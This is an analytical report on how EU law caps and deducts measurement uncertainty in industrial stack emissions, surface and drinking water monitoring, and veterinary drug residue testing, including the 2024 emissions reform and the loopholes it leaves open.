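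The differences also include the reference method's errors, but the test attributes all the scatter to the AMS, as Graham points out. The next table uses figures from Speziale to compare the uncertainty allowed at certification with the uncertainty allowed by the reference method's standard. It also combines the two as if they were independent and entirely random.

| Pollutant | Legal cap (% of ELV) | AMS at certification (%) | Reference method (%) | Combined (%) |
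|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO | 10 | 7.5 | 6 | 9.6 |
| SO2 | 20 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| NOx | 20 | 15 | 10 | 18 |
| Dust | 30 | 22.5 | 20 | 30.1 |
| Organic carbon | 30 | 22.5 | 15 | 27 |
| HCl | 40 | 30 | 30 | 42 |

For SO2, the reference method may be less certain than the instrument it calibrates. If an automated measuring system (AMS) and a test team each only just met their own requirements, they would usually fail the variability test for SO2 and would fail it more often than not for HCl.

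The operator carries out QAL3 itself, and nobody from an accredited laboratory has to be present. At regular intervals, typically every eight days to a month, the operator tests the instrument with reference gases of known concentration (or an equivalent reference material) and plots the readings on a control chart. If the readings drift beyond the chart's limits, the instrument needs adjusting or servicing.

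The laboratory returns for the annual surveillance test. It checks that the instrument works and takes at least five more pairs of measurements to see whether the scatter is still acceptable and the calibration line is still valid. According to Graham, this normally takes one day, and the tolerance for scatter is wider than at QAL2. Since 2024 the European Union has required operators of large combustion plants to tell the authority the results of these checks without undue delay.

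Together these checks make it hard to keep a really bad instrument in use, but they are weaker against bias. If the test team's method reads 10% low, the calibration line will too, and so will every half-hourly value until the next calibration. A later test with the same method may well repeat the error. Speziale and Robinson, in Envirotech Online, say a compliance assessment should count calibration against a poorly performing reference method as a source of uncertainty.

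The certified uncertainty can also be too low. Certification adds up a list of error sources, whereas in a comparison between laboratories, several teams measure the same gas with their own equipment. Brinkmann and colleagues report that these comparisons generally find a higher uncertainty, partly because they include sampling and human error.

### Can anyone measure the "actual" uncertainty?

These gaps matter for any rule that deducts the actual uncertainty. The European Commission proposed estimating this uncertainty from the QAL2 variability test until CEN develops something better. It acknowledged that the test doesn't give the true uncertainty of an AMS, but considered it the most pragmatic option because no standard provides a complete calculation. Speziale and Robinson had already rejected the idea as technically unsound. They held that the total uncertainty must cover the AMS, the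 reference method and the quality assurance procedure itself.

The proposal would also give operators a reason to prefer a careless calibration. Suppose the AMS has a random error with a standard deviation of 8 mg/m³. If the reference team's error has a standard deviation of 5 mg/m³, the differences between the two have a standard deviation of 9.4 and the operator may deduct about 18. If the team's standard deviation is 15, that of the differences rises to 17, which still passes the test, and the deduction becomes 33. An operator who can choose the laboratory would gain 15 mg/m³ of allowance, possibly for five years, by picking the less precise one.

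Under the flat deduction, the same operator would want the careful team, because scatter in the measurements can only make it fail. This is a good argument for the flat deduction, even though it is generous. Deducting the actual uncertainty is fairer in principle, but it requires an estimate that the operator and its contractors can't influence.

### How countries differ

According to Brinkmann and colleagues, subtracting the measurement uncertainty is the most common way to handle it for emissions to air in the EU. However, countries differ in the details, some of which change the outcome.

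*Monitoring stack emissions* lists separate maximum uncertainties for periodic tests in England and Wales. Most are tighter than the EU's caps for continuous monitoring. The maximum is 10% for NOx, 15% for organic carbon, 30% for HF, and 20% or 30% for HCl, depending on the method. For SO2, it is 20% with the standard wet-chemistry method and 15% with an instrumental one. Several of these figures come directly from the standards for the reference methods.

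The English percentages apply to the reading instead of the limit. With a limit of 10 and an uncertainty of 30%, a plant fails above 14.3 if the regulator deducts 30% of the reading, and above 13 if it deducts 30% of the limit. The difference is small for NOx and grows with the percentage. The regulator also lets measuring teams add the uncertainty of the oxygen correction to the listed maximum.

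For some pollutants, including mercury and other metals, the regulator based the cap on the uncertainties that monitoring organizations themselves apply. This keeps the cap realistic, but if most laboratories overstate their uncertainty, the cap will be high enough to allow the overstatement.

A tight cap can also work against the operator by shifting much of the risk of measurement error from the plant's neighbors to the operator. Lewandowski and Woodfield estimate the uncertainty of dioxin measurements at 50% to 100%, but operators in England may subtract at most 30%. If those estimates still hold and the errors are normal, a plant exactly at its dioxin limit would fail between 5% and 20% of its tests. If the operator could subtract the full uncertainty, the plant would almost never fail.

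Countries also treat repeated tests differently. Germany and the United Kingdom assess each periodic result separately, while Italy and the Netherlands average the results first. The Dutch authority divides the uncertainty by the square root of the number of measurements before deducting it. Suppose three NOx tests give 212, 215 and 218 against a limit of 200, each with an uncertainty of 20. Assessed separately, all three pass, because deducting 20 leaves 192, 195 and 198. The Dutch authority would deduct 20/√3, or about 11.5, from the average of 215 and get 203.5, which is over the limit.

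The Dutch method can be the more lenient one. If the results are 190, 195 and 235, an authority that checks each result finds a breach, since 235 − 20 is 215. Under the Dutch method the same results pass, because their average is about 207, which falls to 195 after the deduction. The Dutch deduction is also likely to be somewhat too small, because dividing by √n assumes that the three errors are independent, and three tests by the same team with the same probe probably share some error.

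The Directive's list leaves out several pollutants that permits now cover, and countries have set their own uncertainty caps for these. VDI's *Requirements for maximum measurement uncertainty in continuous emission measurement (AMS)* (2022), a table from the German engineers' association, shows that most of the listed countries allow 40% for ammonia. One allows 30%, and another allows 40% at low concentrations but only 10% above 20 mg/m³. For water vapor, some countries define the percentage relative to the instrument's measuring range and others relative to the measured value.

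### Should the deduction be automatic?

Lewandowski and Woodfield object that automatic subtraction produces negative readings and understates annual emissions. They accept deducting a reasonable part of the uncertainty from a single value close to the limit, but not from every value at every stage of the calculation.

If an incinerator emits 2 mg/m³ of HCl, deducting 4 mg/m³ (40% of the 10 mg/m³ limit) gives −2. The deduction may also be the wrong size, because the percentage describes the uncertainty at the limit, and the instrument's uncertainty in mg/m³ may be different at a fifth of that level. Austria's rules for boilers and gas turbines set negative values to zero, which makes the test slightly stricter. For example, half-hourly readings of 2 and 16 mg/m³ average 5 after the deduction if the negative value stands, and 6 if it is set to zero. England's deduction is proportional to the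 reading, so it never produces a negative value.

They also doubt that percentiles calculated from corrected values are valid. A flat deduction limits this problem, because subtracting 40 from every half-hourly value leaves their order unchanged. The 97% test at 200 becomes a 97% test at 240, which is a more lenient limit but not a statistical error.

Using validated averages to calculate annual totals can cause large errors. An incinerator that emits 100,000 cubic meters of gas an hour for 8,000 hours a year, with an average NOx concentration of 120 mg/m³, releases 96 tonnes of NOx. The total calculated from validated averages would be 64 tonnes, which is a third too low. The error is a larger share of the total at cleaner plants.

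Operators are free to keep the figures from both before and after the deduction, which can solve this problem. Brinkmann and colleagues advise that reports include both sets of half-hourly averages. According to Speziale, EU officials avoided the problem in their review of incineration techniques by collecting plant data from before the deduction. The objection therefore applies to authorities that keep or publish only the validated figures.

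Deducting the full amount from long averages is harder to defend. A monthly average at a power plant is based on about 700 hourly values, but the operator may still subtract the allowance for a single hourly value.

An operator can reply that averaging does not reduce calibration errors. Suppose calibration error and random scatter contribute equally to a half-hourly uncertainty of 40 mg/m³. Each is then about 28. Over a day, the random part falls to about 4 while the calibration part stays at 28, for a total of about 29. Over a month, the total falls only to about 28. A fair deduction from the daily average would then be 29, which is less than the 40 the Directive allows but far more than the 6 obtained by dividing by √48. To set the deduction properly, a regulator would need to know how much of the uncertainty is shared between readings, but the variability test measures only the scatter.

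## Do the caps hold as emission limits fall and the rules are reformed?

The European caps on uncertainty are percentages of the emission limit, so lowering the limit also lowers the uncertainty allowed in milligrams. Most certified instruments could meet the caps at considerably lower limits, but the reference methods that laboratories use to calibrate them often fail to meet their own uncertainty requirements even at today's limits. The European Union has also changed the law on how much operators may deduct for uncertainty. Its plan for applying the change would shrink most deductions but give operators a new reason to prefer imprecise measurements.

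### Why the percentage grows

Some measurement errors are proportional to the concentration. An instrument whose scale is 5% off is wrong by 5 mg/m³ at a concentration of 100 and by 0.5 at a concentration of 10. Other errors stay about the same size in milligrams however clean the gas is, such as a drifting zero point or a trace of contamination on a filter. If the fixed part of the expanded uncertainty is a, the proportional part is b times the concentration c, and the two are independent, then

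relative uncertainty = √(b² + (a/c)²)

With a = 1 mg/m³ and b = 10%, the relative uncertainty is 10% at a concentration of 50 mg/m³, 14% at 10, 22% at 5 and 51% at 2. This instrument would meet a 30% cap at limits down to about 3.5 mg/m³ and exceed it at lower limits, even though its absolute uncertainty falls from 5.1 mg/m³ at 50 mg/m³ to 1.0 mg/m³ at 2 mg/m³.

### What the instruments can do

The European associations for waste-to-energy plants (CEWEP), their equipment suppliers (ESWET) and waste management companies (FEAD) commissioned INERIS, the French institute for industrial risks, to study this problem. The EU was revising its reference documents on best available techniques, which authorities use to set permit limits, and the associations doubted that available measuring equipment could handle lower limits.

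*Study of the performances of existing and under development AMSs* (Raventos and Poulleau, 2017) draws on certificates for automated measuring systems (AMSs), comparisons in which several laboratories measured the same gas, and incinerator calibration reports supplied by industry associations. European experts reviewed the study.

The study judges an instrument partly by its limit of quantification (LOQ), using the rule of thumb that an emission limit should be at least five times the LOQ. It also gives the uncertainty on the instrument's certificate. The last column below uses that uncertainty to estimate how far the emission limit could fall before the instrument no longer qualified for certification, which requires an uncertainty of at most three-quarters of the legal cap. The estimate is pessimistic because it treats the certified uncertainty as a percentage of the present limit and assumes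 that the error in milligrams stays the same as the gas gets cleaner. In each range, the first number is for the average of the three best instruments and the second is for the median instrument.

| Pollutant | Present daily limit (mg/m³) | Certified uncertainty (%) | Lowest limit by the LOQ rule (mg/m³) | Lowest limit for certification (mg/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO | 50 | 3.8–7.4 | 0.35–4.0 | 25–49 |
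| NOx | 200 | 4.7–9.1 | 0.2–4.0 | 63–121 |
| Organic carbon | 10 | 8.7–12.3 | 0.07–0.2 | 3.9–5.5 |
| Dust | 10 | 3.3–6.4 | 0.04–0.3 | 1.5–2.8 |
| SO2 | 50 | 4.6–10 | 0.95–3.0 | 15–33 |
| HCl | 10 | 7.9–11.8 | 0.1–0.9 | 2.6–3.9 |
| HF | 1 | 10.7–24.6 | 0.13–0.48 | 0.36–0.82 |

The instruments are sensitive enough for the present limits, which are all far above five times the median LOQ except for HF, where the limit is about double that. Uncertainty is more of a constraint. An authority could halve the dust or HCl limit and the median instrument would still qualify, but for CO there is almost no room for a lower limit. These figures also understate the total uncertainty, because certification leaves out errors from sampling, data handling and the reference method used to calibrate the instrument on site.

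### What the reference methods can do

In the QAL2 calibration, a laboratory fits a line through paired readings from the AMS and the reference method. The usual technique, ordinary least squares, assumes that the reference values contain practically no error. Raventos and Poulleau found that only the NOx reference method comes close to meeting this assumption. Most of the other reference methods have greater uncertainty than the instruments they calibrate.

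The next table compares the uncertainty each reference method should achieve with the uncertainty INERIS found when different laboratories used it. The last column gives the lowest emission limit at which the laboratories met the method's own requirement, which is separate from the legal cap on the AMS.

| Pollutant | Present daily limit (mg/m³) | Required of the method (%) | Found at the present limit (%) | Lowest limit that meets the requirement (mg/m³) |
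|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO | 50 | 6 | 12 | 120 |
| NOx | 200 | 10 | 6 | 75 |
| Organic carbon | 10 | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Dust | 10 | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| SO2 | 50 | 20 | 16 | 150 |
| HCl | 10 | 30 | 100 | 50 |

For HCl, an uncertainty of 100% means that a true concentration of 10 mg/m³ could produce results anywhere from about zero to 20 mg/m³. The Directive sets no limit for ammonia, but permits often set one at 10 mg/m³, where the study also found an uncertainty of 100%. The study had no robust data for HF. Its SO2 figures are hard to reconcile, because an uncertainty of 16% at a limit of 50 mg/m³ meets the 20% requirement, yet the study reports that laboratories meet that requirement only at 150 mg/m³.

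The laboratories' own calculations don't show how large the uncertainty is in practice. A revised dust standard requires each accredited laboratory to show, by adding up its sources of error, that its uncertainty is no more than 30%. When four laboratories tested the standard, each running two sampling systems side by side, the uncertainty at 5 mg/m³ was between 50% and 70%. Raventos and Poulleau put it at roughly 50% around the present limit of 10 mg/m³, though their summary table gives 60%.

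### Do these results rule out lower limits?

According to the study, lower limits would raise the relative uncertainty significantly and could leave available techniques unable to meet the legal requirements. For dust at a limit of 5 mg/m³, the 30% cap would allow a standard deviation of about 0.77 mg/m³ between the AMS and the reference method, but the spread that the four laboratories found corresponds to 1.3 to 1.8 mg/m³ for the reference method alone. If much of that spread were random, even a perfect AMS would usually fail its calibration test.

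This is a real problem for calibration, but a weaker argument against lower limits. The reference methods already miss their targets at the present limits, so keeping those limits would not fix the methods. Better methods would help whether or not the limits fall, and Raventos and Poulleau name several, including an automatic method for HCl that was then in validation and a laser technique for ammonia. For dust and other pollutants that a team collects by hand, they recommend much larger samples. The gain is modest. Under an empirical rule called the Horwitz model, sampling four times as long reduces the uncertainty by only 20%, whereas it would halve the uncertainty if all the errors were random and independent. For organic carbon, they know of no alternative method.

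A larger percentage uncertainty also doesn't necessarily mean a larger uncertainty in milligrams. At a dust limit of 10 and an uncertainty of 50%, a regulator who deducts the full uncertainty tolerates readings of up to about 15. At a limit of 5 and an uncertainty of 70%, that falls to about 8.5. The lower limit therefore cuts the highest tolerated reading by more than 40%, even when the regulator deducts the full uncertainty. But a fixed percentage cap can't be kept if no competent laboratory can meet it.

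Authorities can also miscalculate in the operator's favor. Suppose a regulator lowers an incinerator's HCl limit from 10 to 6 mg/m³ but keeps the old deduction of 4 mg/m³, which was 40% of the old limit. The plant would then fail only if its measured value exceeded 10 mg/m³, so it could continue emitting as much as the old limit nominally allowed.

### The 2024 reform

A July 2024 revision of the Industrial Emissions Directive addresses that last problem. According to a letter the European Commission sent that November to a forum of member states, industry and environmental groups, the new Article 15a forbids corrections larger than the uncertainty of the measuring method. If the uncertainty of the HCl measurement is 1.2 mg/m³, the operator with a limit of 6 may deduct 1.2 instead of 4, so the plant fails if it measures above 7.2.

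The phrase "the measuring method" leaves room for interpretation. Commenting on the draft in Envirotech Online, Speziale and Robinson noted that, strictly speaking, the text should refer to the uncertainty of the measured results. A method's standard may allow 20% uncertainty, while a careful laboratory using that method achieves 10%. If the phrase refers to the uncertainty the standard allows, the operator could hire the careful laboratory and still claim 20%.

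Article 15a also affects large power stations and incinerators, which must meet both the minimum limits in the Directive's annexes and generally stricter permit limits based on best available techniques. Under the new article, a plant that demonstrates compliance with the permit limits in normal operation counts as complying with the annex limits for the same pollutants. The method for checking the permit limits therefore determines compliance with both sets.

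The article left that method to an implementing act, a set of detailed rules that the Commission was to adopt by 1 September 2026. EEB's *IED and PRTR revision NGO Preliminary assessment* (2022), from a federation of environmental groups, had already noted that the original proposal recognized the problem of differing approaches to uncertainty but put off the details. The Commission hired a consultancy, Logika Group, and planned to consult on a first draft in the second quarter of 2025. It is unclear whether the Commission met the 2026 deadline, so its letter remains the best guide to what the method may contain.

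National governments are late as well. *Bruselas abre expediente a los 27 por retrasar las normas de emisiones* (M.G., 2026) reported on 29 September 2026 that the Commission had opened proceedings against all 27 member states for delaying the new industrial emissions rules.

A separate proposal to simplify EU environmental law could determine when Article 15a takes effect. The governments' negotiating position, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), does not change the article's text or the percentage caps. Article 15a would apply to a plant that had its permit and was running before 1 July 2026 once the authority grants or updates the permit under the new rules. The authority would have to do this within four years of new EU conclusions on best available techniques for the plant's main activity, or by 1 September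 2036 if that is earlier. Until then, the plant would follow the old version of the Directive.

Under the long transition, an incinerator could keep deducting a flat 40 mg/m³ of NOx for up to another decade. This isn't necessarily a new concession, because the Council is moving transitional rules that were already in the 2024 revision.

The Council's text would also change what some plants have to measure. Combustion plants that burn gas with more than 20% hydrogen could swap their NOx concentration limit for an annual limit in tonnes. To calculate the tonnes emitted, an operator has to measure gas flow as well as concentration. Speziale and Robinson list flow, missing data and unit conversion as additional sources of uncertainty in such totals. The present caps don't cover these sources because they apply only to concentrations.

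### What would the planned deduction do?

Under the European Commission's proposal, operators would deduct the actual expanded uncertainty, taken for now from the QAL2 variability test, instead of the flat percentage. For NOx, this would probably halve the deduction. At a limit of 200 mg/m³, the flat deduction is 40 mg/m³. The INERIS figures imply an uncertainty of about 18 mg/m³ for the median instrument and 12 mg/m³ for the reference method, which combine to about 22 mg/m³ if the errors are independent. With the best instruments, the combined uncertainty is about 15 mg/m³.

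An operator could still raise the deduction by making the calibration noisier, but only to about 39, because an instrument fails the variability test if the standard deviation of the differences exceeds 19.9.

For an AMS whose random error has a standard deviation of 8, the deduction was about 18 with a precise reference team and 33 with an imprecise one. If each day's error lasts all day, an operator who wants a 97.5% chance of passing each day can run at 203 mg/m³ with the precise team and 218 with the imprecise one. Under today's flat rule, it can run at 224, so an operator who exploits the new rule by using an imprecise team still has to emit less than it may now. The exploit mainly harms the quality of the data, because an imprecise team also produces a less reliable calibration line.

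The deduction would also depend partly on chance. If the true standard deviation is 10, an estimate from 15 pairs of measurements can easily fall anywhere from about 6 to 14. The deduction for the same instrument could then be as low as 12 or as high as 27, and it would stay at that level until the next calibration.

Speziale and Robinson objected that QAL2 doesn't capture the total uncertainty, and for HCl the variability test can miss most of it. At a limit of 10 mg/m³, the test allows an uncertainty of about 3.9 mg/m³ between the two methods, but INERIS found an uncertainty of about 10 mg/m³ for the reference method alone. In a calibration that passes, at most about 3.7 mg/m³ of that can appear as scatter. The remaining 9.3 mg/m³ or so (the two parts combine as squares) would have to be an error common to all 15 pairs, which shifts the calibration line without widening the scatter. The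 operator would deduct at most 3.9 mg/m³, although the readings could be wrong by far more.

Imprecise use of the reference method can also make a good AMS look worse than it is and even fail the test, according to a note in the European standard for these calibrations that Raventos and Poulleau quote. The QAL2 figure is thus too high when the reference team is imprecise and too low when the team is consistent but biased. An operator could benefit from either error by choosing a team whose measurements scatter widely or one that reads low.

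### Periodic tests and very low concentrations

For periodic tests, the European Commission proposed to subtract the uncertainty from each sample and then average the results. Three NOx results of 212, 215 and 218, each with an uncertainty of 20, would average 195 after the deduction and pass against a limit of 200, although the Dutch method would fail them. Results of 190, 195 and 235 would average 187 and also pass, although an authority that checks each result separately would find a breach. The proposal therefore combines the more lenient part of each national approach, though its rules on outliers or on the frequency of exceedances could limit the effect.

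The letter also left the calculation of uncertainty for periodic tests out of the planned method, on the ground that every accredited laboratory should already be able to state its own. The laboratory that the operator hires would then supply the number that the operator deducts. Speziale and Robinson's warning about poor laboratories applies most directly here. In their example, the laboratory's uncertainty is 50% of the limit, so a plant with a limit of 10 passes with readings of up to 15 if the operator may deduct all of it. If the authority accepts no more than 10%, the plant passes only with readings of up to 11.

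The Commission left the question of low concentrations to the European standards committees. Where the uncertainty exceeds the permitted maximum because the concentration is low, the operator would report this and the national authority could choose to take it into account. That is reasonable as long as no better method exists. However, it weakens the cap at the cleanest plants, where INERIS found the methods least reliable, and it lets countries treat the same result differently.

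### Where an operator could still gain

The most obvious way to exploit the rules is through the choice of calibration team. Speziale and Robinson point out that the annual surveillance test may not detect a change in the calibration, so an operator who liked the result of a poor calibration might keep using it for years.

The two methods can also disagree because they measure different things. The HCl reference method collects all gaseous chlorides and reports them as HCl, while an AMS may respond only to HCl. In a large chimney, the gas may not be well mixed, so two probes a short distance apart draw different samples. Both effects widen the differences in the variability test, which would increase the deduction under the Commission's plan. An operator who corrected such a problem would therefore get a smaller deduction.

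Operators also have discretion in handling data, for example in how they fill gaps when calculating a daily average. In periodic tests, the laboratory can choose high estimates for the sources of error that it judges from experience. If a permit allows more than one standard method, the operator can also choose one that tends to give lower readings or has a larger uncertainty.

Oversight varies. EU law usually lets each member state decide how to ensure that operators' own monitoring is reliable, according to *Self monitoring guidance* from IMPEL, a network of European environmental authorities. A government could close several of these loopholes without changing EU law, for instance by having the authority choose the calibration laboratory.

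### Do operators exploit uncertainty?

Emitters have a clear incentive to inflate uncertainty, but the claim that they do so is inferred from that incentive. Speziale and Robinson call the advantage theoretical and cite no audit, prosecution or study of operators who chose a laboratory for its imprecision. INERIS studied how well the methods perform, not how operators choose among them.

The INERIS results give some reason to doubt that laboratories routinely overstate their uncertainty to please customers. If they did, one would expect their calculated figures to exceed the spread between laboratories, but the study found that the figures are often lower. Accreditation helps explain this, because a laboratory has to show that it meets the method's maximum uncertainty and so has a reason to calculate a small figure. A laboratory well below the maximum could still add a few points for a customer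 without endangering its accreditation, and a comparison of methods on a test bench would not reveal it.

High uncertainty at a plant is not evidence of manipulation either. The accredited laboratories in the INERIS comparisons had no incentive to favor an operator, and their HCl results still had an uncertainty of 100% at the present limit. An auditor would need more specific evidence, such as declared uncertainties that cluster just below the maximum or operators near their emission limits who switch to less precise laboratories. If plants move from the flat deduction to the actual one at different times over the next decade, regulators could also check whether the scatter in their calibrations increases after the change.

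## What must laboratories achieve before their water and food results count?

EU law caps the uncertainty of chimney measurements and then lets the operator deduct it from the result. It sets similar caps for water and food but doesn't always allow the deduction. These caps are among the minimum performance criteria that a laboratory's method normally has to meet before an authority uses its results to judge compliance. The criteria apply at the concentration of the legal limit, because a method that works well in heavily polluted water may be useless for deciding whether a cleaner river complies.

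### Surface water

The EU sets environmental quality standards for pollutants in rivers, lakes and coastal waters, many of them as annual averages. Member states monitor these pollutants through laboratories their authorities appoint. *Commission Directive 2009/90/EC* (2009) requires a laboratory's method to have an expanded uncertainty of at most 50% at the level of the quality standard, and a limit of quantification (LOQ) of at most 30% of the standard. The standard for anthracene, a component of coal tar, is 0.1 micrograms per liter (µg/l), so the uncertainty at that level can be at most 0.05 µg/l and the LOQ at most 0.03 µg/l.

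An uncertainty of 50% is large, but it doesn't loosen the standard, because the authority compares the year's average with the standard without subtracting the uncertainty. If the errors are random, averaging twelve monthly samples also reduces the uncertainty from 0.05 µg/l to about 0.014 µg/l.

The LOQ is a serious obstacle for very toxic substances. The latest revision of the rules, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/805* (2026), adds several extremely low standards. The table lists some of them for rivers and lakes, in picograms (trillionths of a gram) per liter, and the highest LOQ that meets the 30% criterion for each.

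| Substance | Use | Standard (pg/l) | Highest LOQ (pg/l) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diclofenac | Painkiller | 40,000 | 12,000 |
| Imidacloprid | Insecticide | 6,800 | 2,040 |
| Ethinylestradiol | Contraceptive hormone | 17 | 5.1 |
| Deltamethrin | Insecticide | 1.7 | 0.51 |

In coastal waters, the standards for these four substances are about ten times lower still. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge that methods on the market are not always sensitive enough for the standards on their list.

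If no method meets both criteria, a member state must use the best available techniques "not entailing excessive costs". The European Commission's directive neither defines excessive costs nor sets a maximum uncertainty or limit of quantification for these cases.

### How a pollutant can drop out of the assessment

When the authority calculates the annual average, it enters half the LOQ for every sample below the LOQ. If the resulting average is below the LOQ, the authority reports it as "less than limit of quantification". This substitution does little harm when the method meets the criteria, because half the LOQ is then at most 15% of the standard.

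Suppose the best method a country can get at a reasonable cost for measuring ethinylestradiol has an LOQ of 100 pg/l. A river contains 80 pg/l all year, nearly five times the standard of 17 pg/l. All twelve monthly samples come back as "less than 100", so the authority enters 50 for each, calculates an average of 50 and reports "less than LOQ".

The 2013 version of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2008/105/EC* (2008) excludes a result from the river's overall chemical status if the average is "less than LOQ" and the LOQ of the best affordable technique is above the standard. A river has good chemical status only if every listed pollutant meets its standard, so this river should fail. Instead, the authority ignores ethinylestradiol and can rate the river as good if everything else complies.

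The exemption can also discard a result when the laboratory has clearly measured the pollutant. If eleven samples are below 100 pg/l and one contains 600, the calculated average is 96, which is still below the LOQ. Yet the one high sample adds 50 pg/l to the annual average, which would be about three times the standard even if the other eleven contained no hormone. Many pollutants have a maximum for individual samples that would catch such a peak, but ethinylestradiol doesn't.

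There is still a good argument for the exemption. Without it, entering half the LOQ would give even a perfectly clean river an average of 50 pg/l, so every river in the country would fail.

The exemption discourages a country from making small improvements to its laboratories. While the LOQ is above the standard, a river can fail or get a result that doesn't count, but it can't pass. Lowering the LOQ from 100 to 50 would make the river at 80 fail without letting the country show that any river complies. To show that, the country would need an LOQ of 17 or less, and to meet the criterion it would need about 5.

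Imprecision here benefits the member state, which avoids having to plan measures against the pollutant, and anyone who discharges it. The state gains less if the river already fails for another pollutant, such as mercury, because missing a hormone then doesn't improve the river's overall rating. Member states reported good chemical status for only 38% of their surface water bodies in 2021, partly because mercury and other persistent pollutants are so widespread.

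The main check is that member states must publish their methods' limits of quantification (LOQs) in their river basin management plans, along with how the methods perform against the criteria. If one country's LOQ is ten times its neighbor's, an outsider can ask why the first country considers the better method too expensive.

The European Parliament and Council also restrict switching between water, sediment and living organisms, so a country can't escape a standard by testing for a pollutant where it is harder to measure. A country may test a material other than the prescribed one if its method for that material meets the performance criteria. If no material has a method that meets them, the country's method must perform at least as well as the one available for the prescribed material.

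### What did the 2026 revision change?

The exemption remains unchanged in the revision but will probably matter more. From 22 December 2027, new standards apply to 25 substances and groups of substances, and revised standards apply to 14 existing entries. Where methods can't measure reliably at the new standards, regulating more pollutants may only produce more results that don't count.

The revision does tighten the rules for groups of pollutants. When an authority adds up the members of a group, it enters zero for each one below its LOQ, so an insensitive method makes the total look smaller. The group standard for PFAS, a family of very persistent industrial chemicals, is 0.077 micrograms per kilogram (µg/kg) of fish, after weighting each substance by its toxicity. One of them, perfluorononanoic acid, has a weight of ten, so 0.009 µg/kg of it adds 0.09 to the total and is enough to put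 a fish over the standard. If the laboratory's LOQ is 0.01 µg/kg, however, the authority would enter zero for that substance.

Under the revision, the performance criteria apply to each substance in the PFAS group and take into account the need to measure its share of the total. By that logic, the limit of quantification for perfluorononanoic acid should be no more than about 0.0023 µg/kg, which is 30% of the amount that would reach the standard by itself. The revision doesn't give such a figure, so member states may interpret the requirement differently.

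Cost may also become a weaker excuse for inadequate measurements. The European Commission must report by 11 November 2027 on options for a joint EU monitoring facility, which could give smaller countries access to better instruments. But using it would be voluntary, and a country that benefits from not knowing the results would have little reason to send samples.

A trial of biological tests could show how much pollution goes undetected under the exemption. For two years from 2030, member states must test selected waters for their total estrogenic effect, at sites where they also measure three estrogenic hormones chemically. If the biological tests repeatedly find an effect where the chemical result was "less than LOQ", the chemical methods are probably missing something. Member states may not use the biological results to rate the water during the trial.

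One new provision may also reward insensitive monitoring. It allows a construction project to harm a water body temporarily if the impact is "no longer detectable" after one year, or after three years at most for effects on plants and animals. The less sensitive the monitoring, the sooner an impact becomes undetectable, which benefits the developer. The provision excludes harm from direct discharges of pollutants, and it requires an assessment by a competent authority beforehand and a check afterward. The European Parliament and Council also want tailored monitoring where the usual program would be inadequate. How well this works will depend on whether authorities specify in advance how small a change the monitoring must detect.

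Poor laboratory methods have also influenced the limits. The groundwater limit of 0.1 µg/l for a single pesticide dates from the 1980s, when the sensitivity of laboratory methods restricted how low it could be set. According to the revision, this limit may be too weak to protect people and the environment. The revision calls for the European Commission to reconsider it in a review due by May 2032.

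### Drinking water

For drinking water, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2020/2184* (2020) sets a separate maximum uncertainty for each substance, as a percentage of its limit. It is 15% for chloride, 25% for copper and cadmium, 30% for arsenic, 40% for benzene and 50% for bisphenol A. As with surface water, the LOQ may be at most 30% of the limit. If a laboratory can't achieve 50% uncertainty for benzo(a)pyrene, a carcinogen formed by burning, it may use the best available technique, with an uncertainty of up to 60%. This exception is narrower than the general one for surface water.

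The European Parliament and Council also forbid using these uncertainties as a tolerance on top of the limits. The limit for arsenic is 10 µg/l, so the uncertainty may be up to 3 µg/l. If a laboratory measures 12 µg/l, deducting 3 µg/l would leave 9 µg/l and the water would pass. The ban rules out that deduction, so 12 µg/l is a breach, as it is under simple acceptance.

The water supplier is the party that stands to gain from imprecision, particularly if it hires the laboratory or runs its own. The table shows the supplier's chance of passing when arsenic is just below or just above the limit, for a laboratory at the maximum uncertainty of 3 µg/l and for one with an uncertainty of 1 µg/l.

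| True arsenic level (µg/l) | One test, U = 1 | One test, U = 3 | Four tests in a row, U = 1 | Four tests in a row, U = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 98% | 75% | 91% | 31% |
| 11 | 2% | 25% | under 0.1% | 0.4% |

A supplier over the limit gains from using the less precise laboratory, but the gain almost disappears after four tests. A compliant supplier has a strong reason to pay for precision, as is usual under simple acceptance.

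The ban covers the maximum uncertainties in the directive's table, so a supplier could argue that it may still deduct the smaller uncertainty its own laboratory achieved. That would defeat the ban's purpose. Oddly, the law would also bar a standard allowance but permit one that the supplier's contractor calculates. An explicit ban on deducting any uncertainty would settle the matter.

### Veterinary drugs

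Medicines given to farm animals can leave residues in meat, milk and eggs. Regulation (EU) 2021/808 sets the performance criteria for the official laboratories that test for these residues. Unlike the drinking water rules, it factors the laboratory's own measurement uncertainty into the decision on whether a sample complies.

For an authorized drug, the laboratory calculates a decision limit, written CCα, by adding 1.64 times the standard uncertainty to the legal residue limit. A result at or above CCα counts as a violation, so a sample exactly at the residue limit has at most a 5% chance of being wrongly failed.

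If the residue limit is 100 µg/kg, a laboratory with a u of 10 has a decision limit of 116, and one with a u of 20 has a decision limit of 133. Meat that really contains 130 µg/kg would pass about 9% of the time at the first laboratory and 56% of the time at the second. The food business, or the farmer who supplied it, therefore gains from a poor laboratory, just as a plant operator does under the subtraction rule.

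Two things limit that gain. In official controls, the authority picks the laboratory, so the business can't choose an imprecise one. The regulation also limits how much a method's results may vary within a laboratory. For residues between 10 and 120 µg/kg, the standard deviation may be at most 25% of the value. If this variation were the only source of uncertainty, the decision limit in the example could not exceed 141.

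Screening tests, which laboratories often use to quickly pick out suspicious samples for expensive confirmatory analysis, work differently. For these tests, the regulation uses the detection capability (CCβ), the lowest concentration that the test detects at least 95% of the time. For an authorized drug, CCβ must be no higher than the residue limit. This requirement for statistical power penalizes laboratories for imprecision.

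A screening test with a standard deviation of 10 µg/kg has to flag every result above about 84 µg/kg to catch 95% of samples at 100 µg/kg. If the standard deviation is 20, it has to flag every result above 67. A harmless sample at 70 then has a 56% chance of going to confirmation, instead of 9%. The noisier test gives the laboratory more confirmation work, but consumers are equally protected at this stage.

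The rules are stricter for banned drugs, which have no permitted level. The allowed chance of a false fail is 1%, which by itself would raise the decision limit. For some banned drugs, however, EU law also sets a concentration at which authorities must act (0.15 µg/kg for the antibiotic chloramphenicol), and the laboratory's decision limit may not be higher than that. A laboratory that can't reliably confirm the drug at that level has to improve its method.

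### Pesticides and the fixed 50%

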